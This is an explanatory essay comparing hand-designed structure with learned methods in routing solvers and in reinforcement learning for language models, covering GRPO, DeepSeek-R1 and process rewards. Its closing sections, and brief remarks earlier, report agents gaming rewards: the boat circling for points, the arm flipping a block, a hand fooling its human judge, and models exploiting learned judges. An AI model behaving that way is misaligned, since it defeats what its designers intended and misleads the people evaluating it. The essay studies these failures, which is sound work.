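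LKH-3 improves a complete tour by removing a few links and reconnecting the pieces. In the three-customer example, it could start from the 13 km route and remove the links 1 → −1.5 and 4 → 0, which total 6.5 km. Joining 1 to 4 and −1.5 to 0 adds only 4.5 km and gives the best route. Trying every such change would be far too slow for a large problem, so LKH-3 gives each city a short list of candidate neighbours, which it can draw up by either of two hand-designed methods. *Reinforced Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun Algorithms for the Traveling Salesman Problems* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2022) explains this design and adds reinforcement learning to this kind of search instead of replacing it.

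Hybrid genetic search, or HGS, is a leading program for vehicle routing. Vidal (2020), in *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP*, describes an open version that keeps a collection of plans and repeats these steps:

1. Choose two plans from the collection, favouring those that are short and unlike the others.
2. Copy a random stretch of customers from one plan, then add the missing customers in the order of the other.
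3. Divide this sequence into vehicle trips in the best possible way.
4. Improve the plan with small changes, such as moving a customer to another trip. Most of these changes involve only customers who are close together.
5. Add the plan to the collection. When the collection gets too large, remove duplicates and the worst plans.

HGS also searches plans with overloaded vehicles, because the best plans often come close to the capacity limit. It adds a penalty for each unit of excess load and adjusts the penalty until about 20% of the plans stay within the limit. The dock robot's adjustable collision penalty works similarly, but HGS returns only a plan with no overloaded vehicles.

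Vidal added a new kind of change that swaps two customers between trips and puts each one wherever it fits best on its new trip. He proved that the program needs to check only four positions for each customer: the place the other customer left and the three best places before it left. On 100 standard problems with 100 to 1,000 customers, the new HGS had an average gap of 0.11%, compared with 0.21% for the 2012 version, 1.00% for LKH-3 and 4.01% for Google's general-purpose OR-Tools. Each program had 4 to 40 minutes per problem, depending on the problem's size.

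The hand-designed solvers contain a lot of human knowledge, but nearly all of it is about how to search. Their designers don't specify which customers to group together. The solvers also find better routes when given more time, and *The Bitter Lesson* recommends search as well as learning. Their success therefore counts against leaving out expert knowledge, but not against relying on computation.

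### The 2026 benchmark

Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, first tested learned solvers in the usual way, on randomly scattered stops. With 100 stops, the learned solver ICAM had a gap of 0.15%, and DRHG had a gap of 0.0003%. The simple rule of always going to the nearest stop had a gap of 25%. Another simple rule, random insertion, takes the stops in random order and puts each one where it lengthens the tour least, and it had a gap of 9.7%.

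They then ran a harder test on 228 travelling salesman problems from established collections, including national maps, circuit designs and clustered stops. The largest had almost 100,000 stops. Each learned solver had to use the same trained network for every problem, without extra training or tuning. The table shows average gaps by number of stops.

| Method | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 | All solved | Problems solved |
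|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 228 |
| DRHG (learned, repeated improvement) | 0.10% | 1.46% | 4.46% | 1.71% | 228 |
| L2R (learned, one pass) | 5.89% | 9.22% | 8.52% | 8.06% | 228 |
| BQ (learned, one pass) | 5.00% | 19.03% | 52.00% | 14.02% | 164 |
| Random insertion | 10.60% | 15.32% | 16.37% | 14.12% | 228 |
| L2C-Insert (learned, one pass) | 4.39% | 18.12% | 30.94% | 16.77% | 228 |
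| Nearest stop | 25.29% | 26.66% | 25.01% | 25.88% | 228 |

The averages include only the problems that each method solved. A method failed on a problem if it ran out of memory, took more than ten hours or produced a tour at least twice as long as the best known. BQ's overall average is similar to random insertion's, but BQ solved only 4 of the 50 largest problems. If its average for each size also held for the problems it failed to solve, its overall gap would be about 22%.

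L2R, which builds its tour in a single pass, was much better than both simple rules at every size. DRHG came closer to LKH-3 by repeatedly removing part of a tour and rebuilding it with a learned rule. But on problems with fewer than 1,000 stops, it took almost 13 minutes on average, compared with 8 seconds for LKH-3.

Learned solvers had a clearer advantage in speed on the largest problems. L2R took under three minutes on average, compared with about four hours for LKH-3. A company that needs a usable tour quickly might prefer L2R, although LKH-3's tours are far better.

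The vehicle routing test used 110 problems, of which 99 had fewer than 1,000 customers. The overall averages therefore mostly reflect small problems.

| Method | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 | All solved | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-II (hand-designed) | 0.57% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 0.68% | 110 |
| HGS (hand-designed) | 0.29% | 3.59% | 7.86% | 0.85% | 110 |
| ReLD (learned, one pass) | 4.10% | 10.22% | 11.27% | 4.58% | 107 |
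| L2R (learned, one pass) | 8.16% | 11.62% | 11.08% | 8.48% | 110 |
| DRHG (learned, repeated improvement) | 11.11% | 17.95% | 16.95% | 11.74% | 110 |
| SIL (learned, repeated improvement) | 21.38% | 8.28% | 7.40% | 20.02% | 110 |
| Nearest customer | 21.17% | 15.18% | 11.80% | 20.39% | 110 |

DRHG was the best learned solver on the salesman problems, but on the largest vehicle routing problems it did worse than the nearest-customer rule. SIL did slightly better than HGS on those problems. A study that compared SIL only with HGS could report this as a win for learning, although the hand-designed AILS-II had a gap of only 1.58%. Ba and colleagues say that many earlier claims that learned solvers did better relied on outdated baselines or on settings that put the hand-designed programs at a disadvantage.

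HGS did worse here than in Vidal's own tests partly because it had only about a seventh as much time per customer.

### Why learned solvers fell behind

Ba and colleagues blame narrow training data. The networks were trained on uniformly scattered stops, and many did poorly on clustered stops or much larger maps. Robot policies trained in simulators have a similar problem in real homes. The researchers don't consider this a fundamental limit of learned solvers, but they didn't test this by retraining the solvers on more varied maps.

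They also point out that the search methods around the networks are often simpler than those in the best hand-designed programs. In one of their tests, hand-designed search accounted for most of the quality of a learned solver's final tours. The solver, GFACS, uses learned scores to build tours, then improves them with ordinary local search. On traveling salesman problems with fewer than 1,000 stops, its average gap was 0.72%. When they turned off local search in the last round and took the best tour from that round, the gap was 31.64%.

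Structure also helped the networks themselves. The only learned solvers that completed every problem in both tests were L2R, DRHG and the repeated version of SIL. All three use techniques that reduce the number of options the network has to consider. L2R, for instance, narrows the options by distance. Limiting the choice to nearby stops rules out some good routes, but the network no longer has to learn that the next stop is rarely far away.

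### When the same customers come back

Many delivery firms serve the same customers repeatedly, so they don't need a solver that works on every map. In *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) created fixed sets of 200 to 10,000 customers and drew 100 customers from one set for each training or test problem. They trained four learned solvers on each set and compared them with LKH-3 on travelling salesman problems and HGS on vehicle routing.

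With 50 seconds per problem, the best learned solver came within 0.05% to 0.6% of LKH-3 on all seven traveling salesman sets. On six of the seven vehicle routing sets, the best learned solver was 1.2% to 2.3% behind HGS. On the remaining set, which had 10,000 partly clustered customers, three learned solvers beat HGS, one of them by 4.2%.

I would be cautious about that result. If the learned solver's plans were 4.2% shorter, HGS's plans must have been at least 4.4% longer than the best possible on problems with only 100 customers. Vidal found average gaps of less than 0.1% on the standard problems closest to that size, although he gave HGS four minutes instead of 50 seconds. I would check whether both methods solved exactly the same problem before concluding that the learned solver had exposed a weakness in HGS.

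It is also unclear how much the recurring customers helped. Thyssens and colleagues trained three of the solvers on new customers from the same general distribution as well. Training on the recurring set gave better results in only 13 of 24 comparisons, and it usually gave worse results when customers were uniformly scattered, where there was little pattern to learn. The gaps on the salesman problems may therefore be small mostly because the solvers were trained on the same general type of map and the problems had only 100 stops.

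### Deliveries with time windows

Learned solvers have a better chance on problems for which experts have developed fewer good heuristics. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a travelling salesman problem in which a van must visit each customer during a certain period. A mask can easily exclude customers the van has already visited, but the solver may have to plan the rest of the trip to check whether a choice will make the van late for a later customer. With only a simple mask, the learned solver POMO failed to find a valid route for any of the 10,000 test problems.

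In these problems, a solver may never complete a valid route to learn from. Bi and colleagues therefore let their agent try invalid routes during training, with a penalty based on how late the van was and how many customers it reached late. The penalty lets the agent compare failed routes by how close they were to working. Their solver, CaR, learns to build several varied routes and then repair the most promising ones in a few steps.

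| Method | Problems with no valid route found | Time for 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LKH-3, short search | 31.05% | 27 minutes |
| LKH-3, long search | 0.13% | 1.4 days |
| CaR | 0.02% | 2.4 minutes |

On these 100-customer problems, CaR's routes were only about 0.15% longer than those from the long LKH-3 search. CaR ran on a graphics processor, but the difference in speed is large enough that it is likely to be useful for a firm that has to plan thousands of similar rounds quickly.

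Bi and colleagues also tested vehicle routing with time windows, goods to collect and a maximum length for each trip. A strict mask was possible here, but it ruled out more than 60% of the customers and made a good policy harder to learn. With 100 customers, POMO's plans cost 7.0% more than those of OR-Tools. After the researchers relaxed the mask and used penalties during training, POMO's plans cost 1.6% less and were still valid.

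CaR did even better, with costs 2.4% below those of OR-Tools. But OR-Tools is a fairly weak baseline, judging by its 4% gap in Vidal's tests on ordinary vehicle routing. CaR's lead also disappeared on larger problems. Trained on 100 customers and tested on 200, it produced plans that cost 2.1% more than those of OR-Tools.

### An exact objective and decades of expert work

Researchers have studied vehicle routing since at least 1959 and have always been able to measure exactly how good a plan is. This makes human-supplied structure unusually safe. A poor rule for changing routes in HGS produces longer routes, which the program discards, but it leaves the objective unchanged, whereas a bad progress reward can change what the dock robot is trying to achieve.

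Exact scores also help experts improve their methods. Vidal could test a new kind of change on 100 standard problems and see at once whether it helped. Decades of such work have left little room for a learned solver to do better on the standard problems. The results are much weaker evidence about tasks where nobody has a good heuristic to start from, or where people can't state the objective precisely.

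### Learning the objective in Google Maps

Finding the shortest road route for a driver is easy. But drivers also care about tolls, awkward turns and how pleasant a road is, and they usually can't say how many minutes each is worth. The designer therefore has good methods for finding a route but no exact formula for what makes one good, which is the opposite of the problem in vehicle routing.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. The system starts with routes that people took and gives each stretch of road a provisional reward. A planner finds the best routes under those rewards, and training adjusts the rewards until the routes people took score well compared with the alternatives.

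*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applied inverse reinforcement learning to a worldwide road network. Compared with the existing system, the learned rewards raised the share of suggested routes that matched the traveller's own choice by about 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers. In Nottingham, England, for example, Google Maps had been sending drivers on a detour because a gate made a road look private. The gate was almost always open and drivers regularly used the road, so the new system learned to recommend it.

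Here, demonstrations help specify the goal, whereas in most robot training they show how to reach it. People still supply the road map and the planning method. Matching what drivers do is only a substitute for giving them the best route. Drivers may take a road out of habit or because an app told them to, and the system can learn to repeat their mistakes.

### Heuristics written by language models

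People no longer have to design the structure in a routing program themselves. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. It runs and scores each new version, then builds on the best ones. Google reported that a heuristic AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to its computers recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity.

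*Refining Hybrid Genetic Search for CVRP via Reinforcement Learning-Finetuned LLM* (2025) trained a small language model to write the step of HGS that combines two plans into a new one. The model earned reward first for code that compiled, then for code that ran, and finally for code that beat the expert's version. Its best code outperformed the human-written step on problems with up to 1,000 customers. People still supplied much of the structure, since they designed the staged reward and the rest of HGS.

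Like machine-written rewards, these heuristics save designers work but can be wrong. A rule chosen because it worked well in tests with scattered customers, for example, may work badly on clustered ones. But the rule is ordinary code, so an engineer can read it, find the faulty assumption and change it without retraining a network.

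## Rewarding outcomes or steps in language-model agents

Language models can write rewards and heuristics for other programs, but developers also use reinforcement learning to train the models themselves. Like the designer of the dock robot, they must choose whether to reward a model only for a correct result or also for the steps that lead to it.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The reward usually comes only at the end, and the discount factor is usually 1. A language-model agent can also run code, open web pages or use other tools, and whatever a tool returns becomes part of the next state.

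### Results that a program can check

Many tasks in mathematics, coding and web browsing are defined by a goal that a program can check. The program can compare a model's final answer with the known one, run the model's code on a set of tests, or look up whether a restaurant now has a booking for four at 7 pm. It doesn't need to judge how the model reached the goal, but this means the model can pass in ways nobody intended.

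An outcome reward depends only on the final result, and is typically 1 if the result is correct and 0 if not. A process reward scores the steps along the way. Suppose a model has to work out the change from £20 after someone buys four pens at £3 each:

| What the model writes | Outcome reward | Share of steps that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 9 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
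| 4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 8 | 1 | 0 of 2 |

A model's final answer can be right only because two mistakes cancel out. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) points out that even a perfect answer checker rewards lucky guesses like this and punishes sound reasoning that ends in a wrong guess.

Process rewards require a judgment of each step, either by people or by a program that estimates the step's value from outcomes. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, a model can complete the same partial solution many times, and the latest step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. If 6 of 8 completions succeed after step three but only 1 of 8 after step four, step four probably contains a mistake.

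Judging steps is harder for agents that use tools. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that whether a single action is correct is often unclear, so developers have to estimate it from the final outcome. For example, opening a web page that turns out to be irrelevant may be a sensible way to rule it out.

### Group-relative training

A common way to train on outcome rewards is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO:

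1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward.
3. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive results more likely, and those in answers with negative results less likely. It limits the size of each change, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

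In symbols, the result for answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Result for each correct answer | Result for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
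| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on training. But if all eight answers fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The routing solver POMO also compares each attempt with a group average, but it rarely has this problem because even bad tours differ in length.

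A model that solves a question once in 100 attempts gets at least one correct answer in only 8% of groups of eight attempts. Developers can avoid wasting training by automatically choosing questions of suitable difficulty, which amounts to a curriculum that nobody has to write by hand. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) describes methods that try extra questions and keep those with mixed results, and others that use less computation by predicting difficulty in advance.

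### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how well outcome rewards could train a model without worked examples. The researchers started with a large model pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then used GRPO to train it on questions in mathematics, coding and logic, with 16 answers to each question. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps.

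The model received two equally weighted rewards based on fixed rules, one for a correct answer and one for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its instructions were to reason before answering, but they didn't specify how to reason.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both results are far above the average for human competitors.

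The model also learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work, went back over mistakes and tried other approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. The researchers did not directly reward any of this behaviour. They did limit the length of answers, and when they doubled the limit after 8,200 training steps, both accuracy and length jumped.

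DeepSeek's researchers left out worked examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would restrict what the model could discover. The experiment shows that the model didn't need examples to score highly on these tasks, but only a comparison could show whether examples would have held it back.

### Adding human-like examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also poor at following instructions about the form of an answer. For the version it released as a product, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore added examples and further rewards:

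1. R1-Zero produced solutions to thousands of questions, and the researchers kept readable ones with correct answers.
2. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.
3. The original pretrained model learned to imitate these examples.
4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks followed, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
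5. The model then imitated a larger set of examples that also covered tasks such as writing.
6. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report the scores at each stage.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
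|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| After the first examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| After the second set of examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

The additions made R1 much better at following instructions and at coding, with almost no change on the AIME. But R1 never matched R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. The language reward also slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

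Imitating a few thousand examples raised the pretrained model's score from 15.6% to 59.0% (second row), most of the way to R1-Zero's score, with a small fraction of the training. But those examples came from R1-Zero, so finding them had already required reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek found the same pattern in a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The model scored 47.0% on the AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when trained to imitate examples from R1 instead. Demonstrations are evidently a very efficient way to train a model if a stronger one already exists.

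### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek also tried process rewards and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
- A model in training learns to exploit a learned judge of steps, and retraining the judge takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

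The last reason also applies to learned judges of final answers, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds of judge for reasoning tasks. It still considered step-by-step judges useful for choosing among finished answers, and said its failure with them didn't prove the approach can't work.

A process reward that adds up points for correct steps can change which policy is best. A model could earn more by padding its answer with easy, correct steps, just as the simulated bicycle earned more by riding in circles. Potential-based shaping could in principle prevent this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using the fraction of valid steps as the potential, which would leave the best policy unchanged.

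### The earlier evidence for judging steps

The best-known evidence for process supervision is in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, a network that estimates the probability that each step is correct. Its score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities. A ten-step solution with every step at 0.95 scores 0.60, but lowering one step to 0.10 reduces the score to 0.06.

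When the process reward model chose among many solutions to each test problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. These large models were trained on different sets of solutions, but judging steps also worked better in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both methods.

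This doesn't contradict DeepSeek's experience, because Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. That model therefore couldn't learn to produce flawed solutions that the reward model scored highly.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) had already included reinforcement learning in a comparison on school mathematics. Supervising steps made little difference to the number of wrong final answers but a larger difference to the reasoning behind correct ones. When models learned directly from final answers alone, at least 12.4% of their correct answers contained a faulty step, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with process rewards. Human raters often disagreed about the errors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

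A reward model trained on final answers closed most of that gap, reducing the error rate to 5.5%. Its scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a similar idea by rewarding a model only for correctly judging whether a solution's result is right. The model gets better at finding faulty steps because this helps it judge the result.

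### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Process rewards have done better than outcome rewards in several recent experiments, but the process rewards usually also contained extra information.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on school mathematics. It answered 53.8% of test questions correctly when trained with an outcome reward, 63.7% with a process reward, and between 49.3% and 61.1% with mixtures of the two. But the process reward compared each step with a human-written solution, so the model trained with it learned from far more human work.

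On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the solutions from the model trained with process rewards were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome rewards and 56% before training. The paper's summary nevertheless says process rewards led to more valid steps. The process reward seems to have taught the model to produce the expected calculations without connecting them properly.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, avoided human labels by having a language model check each step 16 times and taking a majority vote. They trained a judge on the results, then used its verdicts to train a 7-billion-parameter model. This model averaged 47.4% across six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the known answers.

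That is surprising, since the judge never saw those answers. But the judge was twice the size of the model in training and had learned from an even larger one, so it brought in outside knowledge. Each solution also received only one reward, based on the judge's final verdict after it checked the steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence for careful checking but weaker evidence for rewarding each step. The judge helped much less when it didn't explain its decisions, with an average of 44.1%. Rahman and colleagues also had to deal with models that learned to exploit the judge.

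The benefit of denser rewards may depend on the task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a language model to score progress, rather than a separate reward designed for each environment. Without these scores, training with only a sparse reward took 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rate on simulated robot tasks, but only about 1.1 times as many on reasoning tasks.

### When the reasoning is the result

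A final numerical answer is easy to check, but checking a mathematical proof means checking its reasoning. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to check them. Ten months later, in the company's *DeepSeekMath-V2* paper, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argued that correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning, and that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs.

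They first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing faults, so they trained a second judge to check whether the faults were real. They rewarded the proof-writing model for good proofs and for assessing its own work accurately.

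The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Training now used a learned judge because the goal had become a valid proof, which no simple rule could recognise, but the reward still applied to the whole proof and not to each step.

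Even where final answers are easy to check, developers may want reasoning that people can follow. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer. They cut the reasoning off at different points and measured how likely the model was to give the same answer. If an early cut made no difference, the answer was effectively fixed by that point.

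After training with outcome rewards, accuracy improved, but on 19 of 40 tasks the reasoning mattered less to the answer than before. On tasks where it hardly mattered, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. The outcome reward didn't cover how much the reasoning mattered, but two kinds of human-supplied structure made it matter more. One was a few good worked examples before reinforcement learning, and the other was an extra reward for reasoning that affected the answer. The extra reward didn't reduce accuracy.

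### Pretraining as human-supplied structure

R1-Zero had no worked examples during reinforcement learning, but it was pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, including explanations and solutions. It therefore started with far more human knowledge than AlphaZero got from the rules of chess.

Pretraining makes the sparse reward usable. Without it, a model would face a much harder version of the robot's problem with the doors. If it chose at random from 100,000 tokens and had to produce five particular tokens to answer correctly, it would need 10²⁵ attempts on average. By contrast, R1-Zero's starting average on the AIME was 15.6%, and a model that solves a question that often gets at least one correct answer in 93% of groups of 16.

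DeepSeek's less successful experiments also suggest that the starting model matters. Its first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gains on the AIME, while larger models improved substantially. But size can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning later raised a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version.

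At a conference in July 2026, Sutton argued that language models copy human behaviour without a goal or reward that would let them judge their own actions. He also said that good human data was running out and that agents should learn from their own experience instead. Jin Yezi reported the talk for the Chinese outlet Yicai (金 (2026), in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*).

The usual reply is that pretraining is itself a general method. The model is trained on one simple objective, predicting the next token, with no hand-written rules of grammar or algebra. It improves with more computation and data, which is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton's complaint that language models lack goals also fits pretraining better than the reinforcement learning that now often follows it, since R1-Zero, for example, was trained with a reward.

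His point about data is stronger. Pretraining is a general method, but it depends on human writing, and more computation can't by itself produce more of that. Guo and colleagues take a middle view. They think pretrained models already have great potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can bring it out without many human labels.

### New abilities or existing ones

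If pretraining supplies so much, reinforcement learning might only make a model use abilities it already has. Researchers often test this by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. Suppose the original model can solve 80% of problems, but each only once in 20 attempts, while the trained model can solve 60% of problems, each nine times out of ten. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54% of problems and the original solves 4%. With 100 attempts, the original solves about 80% and the trained model about 60%.

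In some experiments, the original model caught up with the trained one after enough attempts. This suggests that training made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, but somewhat reduced the variety of its solutions.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the choices responsible for the improvement. They compared a model with 4 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on 120 AIME problems:

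| Method | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Original model, with about 4% of its tokens taken from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The third method replaced a token only where the two models preferred different ones. These few replacements recovered about 90% of the improvement. They also changed the text that followed, and answers became nearly twice as long. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined method solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so the original model still had useful variety that training had reduced.

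Zhang and colleagues also tried making the original model favour its own most likely answers more strongly. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make the model more confident, though most of what it added was a small number of decisions about how to proceed.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving simple skills and combining them. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem in about 35% of attempts. This improvement matters in practice, whether it is called a new ability or a more reliable version of an old one.

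### Fixed workflows and trained agents

Developers can also add structure around a language model. In a fixed workflow, they set the order of the steps, such as searching the web, reading three pages, drafting an answer and checking it. An agent trained end to end decides when to search, what to read and when to stop, and is rewarded for the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between reasoning that a model learns through reinforcement learning and reasoning that an external loop imposes on it.

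A fixed workflow needs no training, and an engineer can see which step failed, but the designer has to anticipate what the task will require. An agent trained end to end can change its approach when a search finds nothing, but it needs a practice environment and a reliable checker. On long tasks, it may also take dozens of actions before it receives a reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that process rewards can score individual tool calls, which would give the agent useful feedback sooner if the scores are accurate.

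Evidence from mathematics suggests that a simple workflow can't replace training. DeepSeek had GPT-4o, a model without R1's kind of training, answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, compared with 79.8% for a single answer from R1. The two models had different pretraining, so training for reasoning may not account for the whole gap. DeepSeek also tried to build a tree search like AlphaZero's into training, but a text has far too many possible continuations, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough network to judge them.

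Workflows can still improve a trained model's results a lot. For the hardest proofs, Shao and colleagues had the model write 64 attempts, check each one 64 times, and then revise the best for up to 16 rounds. They designed this procedure by hand for a model that had learned to write and check proofs through training.

These results don't settle which approach is better for using tools. R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and proofs don't involve web pages that change or actions an agent can't undo. A fair test would give the same pretrained model the same tools and computing budget, once in a carefully designed workflow and once with end-to-end training. It would also need tasks that neither the workflow's designers nor the trained agent had seen before, because either could otherwise do well by fitting the test.

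## Whether a bare goal or a detailed reward goes wrong more often

An agent can do very well in training without learning what its designer wanted. This is called specification gaming when the reward is wrong and the agent exploits it, and goal misgeneralisation when the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training.

Suppose the dock robot earns reward whenever its battery gauge shows a full charge. If a restart makes the gauge jump to 100%, the robot can score perfectly with a flat battery by restarting repeatedly, which is specification gaming. Now suppose it earns reward only for docking, but the dock stood at the end of the longest corridor in every training building. In a new building with the dock in a side room, the robot may drive smoothly to the end of the longest corridor and stop, earning no reward. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

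Extra detail in the reward could make one of these failures more likely and the other less likely. Each added term gives the agent one more thing to exploit, but a bare goal leaves more kinds of behaviour consistent with training.

### Rewards that agents exploited

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, in which researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game using the game's own score as the reward. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

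*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to badly designed shaping, the same fault that made the simulated bicycle go round in circles. If the agent had been rewarded only for finishing the race, it would have gained nothing by staying in the lagoon. But it might also have learned nothing, if it never finished a race by chance.

But a reward for an end state can fail too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A better reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. This reward needed more detail about the result, but not about how to move the arm.

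Krakovna and colleagues collected about 60 such cases. In one, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, so the person judging it thought it had grasped the object. In another, a simulated robot exploited a flaw in the physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The collection can't show which kind of reward fails more often, because it leaves out the rewards that worked.

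They also point out that the freedom that lets an agent find loopholes also lets it find good ideas. AlphaGo's most famous move against the champion Lee Sedol surprised experts because nobody had told the program how to play. A stronger learning algorithm finds more good ideas and more loopholes, so a small mistake in a reward may do no harm until the algorithm improves enough to exploit it.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

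Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition. The proxy is the reward that the designer wrote down, and the true reward measures what the designer wants. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the stated score and makes the real result worse.

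Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers below give the value of cleaning each room, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Can a higher proxy score mean a worse result? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
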